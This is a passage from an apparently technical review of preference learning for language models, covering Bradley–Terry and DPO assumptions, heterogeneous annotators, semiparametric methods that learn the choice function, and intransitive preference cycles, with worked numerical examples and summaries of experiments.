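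Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that better data can guarantee Pareto optimality for linear rewards, provided the convex loss meets mild conditions. Each comparison defines a line from one answer's features to the other's, and longer lines influence the weights more. The guarantee holds if the lines have equal lengths and cover all directions evenly. Turning the weights towards a group's own weights then always lowers that group's loss. If the weights contradict a unanimous preference, some turn brings them closer to every group's weights at once and lowers every group's loss, so they cannot be optimal. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may require new comparisons.

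Majority consistency still fails with such data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable in this case, because a group with 51 per cent of the votes would get exactly the weights it wants and the other 49 per cent would have no influence.

### Enforcing the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues impose the axioms directly by adding a separate correction to each answer's linear reward. They use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. A solution always exists, since large enough corrections can produce any ranking. But the corrections apply only to answers in the data, so a developer can use only the linear part on new answers. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for comparisons it ranks incorrectly.

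They tested it on statements written by a language model for public deliberation. Groups of five people had each ranked four statements, and each run used 500 such groups. The table gives the average percentage of preferences that the linear part reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Linear programme, second version | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

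On real preferences, Bradley–Terry training with linear rewards reverses some unanimous choices, but not many. The linear programme has an advantage in this experiment because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the table measures. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals on the comparisons they had used for fitting, so the experiment does not show how well either method ranks new statements.

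### What one policy can recover from pooled choices

Both axioms concern only rankings, but a policy also depends on the size of the reward gaps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) takes the average reward across types of people as the goal and assumes that each type follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model, so DPO's choice model is generally wrong for the pooled data even if it is right for every individual.

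In one example, three equally common types of people judge summaries. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short ones 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium ones 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks them first. With β at 0.1, the best policy for the average reward would take the reference policy's probability of a medium summary relative to a short one and divide it by 28, whereas DPO multiplies it by 1.14.

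No other loss on the same records can correct this reliably. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average reward cannot be learned from anonymous choices. Suppose 60 per cent of choices favour answer A over answer B. This could happen because everyone has a reward gap of 0.41 in A's favour. It could also happen because 80 per cent of people have a gap of 1.10 in A's favour and the rest have a gap of 10 in B's favour, in which case B's average reward is higher by 1.12. Both populations produce the same records.

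The average may not be the right goal. Bradley–Terry measures each person's rewards relative to that person's own randomness, so people who choose very consistently count for more in the average. In the second population, this makes one fifth of the people outweigh the rest.

A developer who knows which pairs of choices came from the same person can estimate how much the reward gaps vary between people and partly correct DPO's loss. If every type of annotator labels every pair of responses, the developer can recover the average reward exactly by applying DPO's loss only to unanimous pairs, with the gap multiplied by the number of types. This works because, under Bradley–Terry, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are e raised to the sum of their reward gaps.

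This wastes most of the data. In the summary example, the three types agree on only 9 per cent of comparisons between medium and short summaries. Shirali and colleagues prove that the waste is unavoidable with more than three types. If a loss depends on the answers only through the policy and the reference, it can recover the best policy only by ignoring every pair on which the types disagree, whether or not it is convex.

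They tested the unanimous-pairs method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's dialogues, relabelled by three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7 per cent of test pairs, compared with 67.4 per cent for DPO on anonymous labels. To get unanimous labels, they resampled the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive or impossible with real people. As a more practical route, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the data with that average and then running DPO.

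## Learning the choice function instead of assuming it

Choices pooled across people generally do not follow the sigmoid, even if each person's choices do, and lapses or flipped labels also change the choice function. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) trains a policy without assuming a particular choice function. How much this can help depends on how much worse the policy would be if trained with the wrong one.

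### The cost of a wrong choice function

Kallus tests the methods on a choice function with an adjustable shift s:

F(z) = ½ σ(4(z − s)) + ½ σ(4(z + s)).

One can think of judges who each add a bonus of s to one of the two answers, half of them to the answer they read first and half to the other. With s = 0, the choice function F is a steep sigmoid. With s = 1.5, the bonus outweighs small differences in quality, so only 56 per cent of judges prefer the higher-reward answer when the reward gap is 1, compared with 94 per cent when the gap is 2.

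Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has two answers to which the reference policy assigns equal probability. The true gap between the better and worse answers is 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. DPO converts the majorities of 56 and 94 per cent into gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, which makes the second preference 11.5 times as strong as the first rather than twice as strong. The table shows the results of scaling both sets of gaps so that the policy's average KL divergence from the reference is 0.2.

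| Gaps used | Better answer, first prompt | Better answer, second prompt | Average gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gaps | 72% | 87% | 0.476 |
| DPO's gaps | 55% | 91% | 0.437 |

DPO ranks both pairs correctly but loses 8 per cent of the possible gain, because it uses too much of the permitted divergence on the second prompt. A wrong choice function can also reverse a ranking when some pairs are compared much more often than others, as in the earlier example with four answers and flipped labels.

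The choice function matters even more for comparisons that are missing from the data. Reward gaps add up, so the probabilities of A beating C and of C beating B determine the probability of A beating B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this inferred probability can be extremely sensitive to the other two when they are close to 0 or 1. In the paper's example, C beats B 2 per cent of the time, and two trained models differ slightly on how often A beats C. The table extends the example to other choice functions.

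| Choice function | A beats B, if A beats C 98.01% of the time | A beats B, if A beats C 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 50.1% | 99.5% |
| Probit | 50.1% | 95.2% |
| Cauchy | 52.5% | 99.99% |
| Straight line (IPO) | 50.0% | 52.0% |

For the sigmoid, Xu and Kankanhalli report 0.96, but the formula gives 0.995. Their theorem covers every smooth, strictly increasing choice function that reaches 0 and 1 only in the limit. It doesn't cover the straight line, which shows no such sensitivity but can still give a wrong answer.

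They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second 99 per cent of the time, and the data contained no comparisons between the first and the third. Under Bradley–Terry, raising the second animal's win rate against the third from 0 to 5 per cent should raise the first animal's win rate against the third from 0 to 84 per cent. The trained models' preference probabilities did jump from almost 0 to almost 1 after small changes in the data, although some jumps occurred where the theory does not predict them.

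### The single-index model

Kallus assumes that each answer has a reward and that people choose one answer over another with probability F(reward gap), where F is unknown except that it is increasing and the same for every prompt. The policy must maximise the average reward while keeping its average divergence from the reference within a limit κ, which replaces a penalty with a fixed β. The theory allows a range of f-divergences, but KL is enough to explain it.

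The best policy within the budget has the same form as in DPO's derivation, with β chosen to use up the budget. If the set of policies under consideration contains this policy, the true reward gap between two answers is βt, where t is the first answer's log-ratio of policy to reference minus the second's. The probability of choosing the first answer is then F(βt). Since F is unknown, we can absorb β into it and write the probability as Ψ(t) for some unknown increasing function Ψ.

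Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two answers influence the choice only through one number, t. DPO fixes Ψ as a sigmoid and searches for the policy, whereas Kallus leaves Ψ open. If the best policy lies outside the set of candidates, people's choices still follow a single-index model, but no candidate has the right index. Each method would then produce its own approximation, and the theory does not bound the resulting error.

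### The missing scale

If we double every gap and stretch Ψ to twice its width, all the choice probabilities stay the same, so no amount of data can determine the scale of the gaps. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, where they apply their method to basketball results. They fix the scale by setting the coefficient of one continuous variable to 1, which in effect measures a team's strength in units of that variable.

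A divergence budget makes the scale unnecessary. After training, Kallus multiplies all the log-ratios by whatever factor makes the average divergence equal to the budget, κ, so doubling every gap leaves the policy unchanged. With one prompt and two answers that start out equally likely, a KL budget of 0.2 gives the better answer a probability of 80.5 per cent whether the majority is 51 or 99 per cent. With more prompts or answers, the relative sizes of the gaps determine how the policy divides the budget.

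The data therefore have to reveal those relative sizes, and they can do so because gaps add up. Suppose that a distorted version m(t) of the true gaps fits the choices equally well. If the distorted gaps also come from a policy, they must add up too, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

The only increasing functions with this property have the form m(u) = au, so they change only the scale. The proof requires triples of answers whose gaps take every value in a range. Like solvability in Debreu's theorem, this requirement can hold only approximately for text.

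The example with two prompts has no triples. For any two gaps in the right order, some increasing F fits the example's majorities, so leaving F unspecified would not recover the lost 8 per cent.

Assuming one F for all prompts is just as important. Zhou and colleagues' axioms yield a separate F for each prompt. Each prompt would then have its own unknown scale, leaving no way to divide the budget between prompts. Kallus also discusses a weaker model, in which F may differ from pair to pair as long as the better answer is chosen more often. Choices then show which answer is better, but generally not by how much.

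### Three ways to train the policy

**Profiling (PSPO).** For each candidate policy, PSPO finds the increasing function from gaps to choice probabilities that makes the recorded choices most probable, and scores the policy by that probability. Suppose four records each list two answers in random order. The gaps between the first and second answers are −1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2, and the first answer loses, wins, loses and wins. The best increasing function gives the first answer probabilities of 0, ½, ½ and 1. The middle two results are averaged because the first answer won at the smaller gap and lost at the larger one. A policy that swapped those two gaps would fit every record perfectly.

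The score depends only on the order of the gaps, so it changes in jumps and is hard to optimise by gradient descent. In practice, training alternates between refitting the choice function and adjusting the policy. Kallus proves that the exact version of the method converges to the best policy as the data grow, but does not establish how fast.

OSPO learns the choice function by regression. For each candidate policy, it estimates the choice probability as the share of records with similar gaps in which the first answer wins. The estimated curve does not have to increase with the gap. Errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. For example, if the curve and its response to changes in the policy are both off by about 0.1, together they contribute an error of about 0.01. Flipping the sign of every gap and reversing the curve gives an equally good fit, so a final step checks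 that larger gaps go with more wins.

RSPO ranks records against one another without estimating the choice function F. Each record's gap z is winner minus loser, and F is assumed to satisfy F(z) + F(−z) = 1. If we reverse the order of the second record's answers, its first answer lost with a gap of −z₂. The first record's first answer won, so its gap z₁ should be larger than −z₂, which means z₁ + z₂ > 0. RSPO maximises the share of pairs of records that satisfy this condition. A misranked record with a gap of −1 satisfies it when paired with a record whose gap is 3, but not with one whose gap is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, while RSPO's objective also depends on how the sizes of gaps compare across prompts.

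For simple sets of policies, the error of both OSPO and RSPO shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. For one richer class, the bounds are about n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many records with OSPO and 4,096 times with RSPO. Both results assume bounded gaps, data that cover the reference policy's answers, and an optimiser that finds the global optimum. They also assume that any policy whose gaps almost determine the true gaps has gaps almost proportional to the true ones.

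### The sigmoid returns in practice

Gradient descent cannot maximise a count, so Kallus replaces RSPO's count with a logistic loss on pairs of records,

−log σ(z₁ + z₂),

and calls the result pairs-of-pairs DPO. The theorem for RSPO does not cover this version. A short calculation shows that it also brings back DPO's choice function. Suppose two comparisons have majorities p₁ and p₂. The favoured answers both win with probability p₁p₂ and both lose with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so the loss on those outcomes is lowest when

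z₁ + z₂ = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + log[p₂/(1 − p₂)].

DPO's best gaps satisfy this equation, and they also minimise the loss on the outcomes where only one favourite wins. So if the policy can fit each comparison separately, pairs-of-pairs DPO has the same optimum as DPO and would lose the same 8 per cent in the earlier example. The two methods can differ only when the policy cannot fit each comparison separately, or before training reaches the optimum.

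### Experiments with a known choice function

The first experiment used a small neural network that chose among ten actions based on 20 random numbers. The reference policy was uniform and the KL budget was 0.2. Kallus trained each method on 1,000 simulated preferences, repeated this 1,000 times, and varied the shift s from 0 to 1.5.

At s = 0, where the sigmoid is correct, all the methods performed well. As s grew, the rewards of DPO and pairs-of-pairs DPO fell, though pairs-of-pairs DPO's fell somewhat less at small shifts. PSPO's reward stayed nearly constant, but OSPO did best at every shift.

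The second experiment started from the language model Qwen3-0.6B. The model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, a Skywork reward model scored them, and a shifted choice function turned the difference in scores into a simulated preference. When the choice function was the sigmoid that DPO assumes, DPO performed about as well as the new methods. With larger shifts, it did worse than they did. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the alternatives, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results.

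Kallus advises reading these results only qualitatively. Each run trained for 100 steps of four pairs, using 400 of the 5,000 pairs, and the evaluation covered 64 prompts and four runs. PSPO and OSPO also needed 5 per cent of the sigmoid mixed in to keep their gradients from vanishing.

The choice function in this experiment lacked the factor of 4, so a given shift does less harm. At s = 1.5, gaps of 1, 2 and 3 have log-odds of 0.62, 1.36 and 2.23. These are roughly proportional to the gaps, so DPO would recover nearly the right relative sizes.

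It is also hard to attribute the success of pairs-of-pairs DPO to its not assuming the sigmoid. At the start of training, its gradient is exactly twice DPO's, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels such constant factors. The two methods therefore take almost the same steps at first and differ only as the gaps grow.

### When the order of the rewards is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model is adequate if it ranks answers in the same order as the true reward, even if its choice probabilities are wrong. They call this property "order consistency". They assume that the probability of an annotator picking the better answer rises from one half up to 1 as the reward gap grows, but they do not specify the shape of the increase.

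In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, because any increasing transformation of them leaves the pick unchanged. RLHF and DPO depend on more than the order, as the two-prompt example showed.

The guarantee for learning the order from noisy labels is weak. With both error parameters set to 0.05, the reward model must agree with 99.75 per cent of the labels. The theorem then ensures that the model ranks at least 75 per cent of pairs correctly, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are less than 97.3 per cent reliable. Human labels are far less reliable than this.

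As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, Sun, Shen and Ton trained an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and used the predicted log-odds as the reward. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs by selecting the best of 500 answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The classifiers usually did better, except when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. However, all the labels were simulated using a reward model and a sigmoid, which is the choice function Bradley–Terry assumes, so the experiments didn't test how much assuming the wrong choice function hurts performance.

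### Tests on human choices

Both of Kallus's experiments generate choices from a reward gap, so they cannot test whether human choices depend on one. Part of the idea does have support. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 73.9 per cent of cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". If there had been only two options, these figures would correspond to a person picking the favoured answer about 85 and 71 per cent of the time. One person's choices thus seem to be partly random, and less so when the preference is strong, as an increasing choice function requires. (The scale also allowed "about the same", so the conversion is rough.)

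Most larger tests use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. These tests therefore assign rewards to models, not to individual answers. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test of whether paired comparisons of any kind fit a given choice function. It finds the rewards that best fit the data and measures how far the observed win rates are from the predicted ones. When the data cover every pair, quadrupling the number of comparisons per pair halves the smallest deviation that such a test can reliably detect, so a wrong choice function can pass when the data set is small. If the test rejects one choice function, another might still fit.

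In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that learning F from the data cannot capture. The same reward gap produces a larger majority when the models are similar, as in He and Natenzon's model of comparability, but F can have only one value for each gap. In 1.8 million Arena votes, choices between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for models from the same laboratory. If the factor multiplies the log-odds, a predicted split of 60 to 40 between two versions becomes about 64 to 36.

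The pattern could arise even if every choice followed Bradley–Terry. Suppose one version of a model scores 1 higher than another on every prompt, and so wins 73 per cent of votes. An unrelated model might score 3 higher on half the prompts and 1 lower on the rest. Its average lead is also 1, but it wins only 61 per cent. Bakshi and colleagues report that the pattern remains after checks for prompt and topic, which makes this explanation less likely. Correcting for the pattern barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so it hardly matters to anyone who wants only a ranking.

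### Cycles

Intransitive choices are a more basic problem. If most people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward can represent those preferences, whatever the choice function, because it would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that this can happen with only three labellers, each of them consistent. If their rankings are abc, bca and cab, each preference in the cycle has a two-thirds majority. Fitted to these preferences, Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. The paper proves that a reward can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle.

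It is hard to establish how common cycles are. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for them in 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, or about 200 votes per pair. At that sample size, chance alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the paper compares the cycles in the data with those in 2,000 data sets simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. It also warns that pooling votes across prompts and people can create cycles. Arena votes therefore cannot show that any individual chooses intransitively between particular answers. Showing that would require the same person to judge all three pairs, as in Davidson and Marschak's experiment with gambles.

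Some developers remove cycles from the preference data before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports on the family of reward models that supplied the scores in the Qwen experiment. It describes human preferences as often intransitive and uses Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation. When labels form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model, the developers correct those labels or give them less weight. This makes the data easier to fit but also removes genuine disagreement like that in the example with three labellers.

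Other methods do not use the reward gap. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on the General Preference Model, which assigns each answer a list of numbers and computes a score for each pair of answers from their lists. The score changes sign when the two answers swap places, but it need not be a difference of rewards. For instance, if three answers are equally spaced around a circle and each pair is scored by the sine of the angle from one to the other, each answer beats the next one around the circle.

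In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the choice probabilities with any machine learning method and compute rankings directly from them. One of their scores, the Borda score, has a clear meaning even when preferences are cyclic. In the three-labeller example, it would rate all three answers equally.
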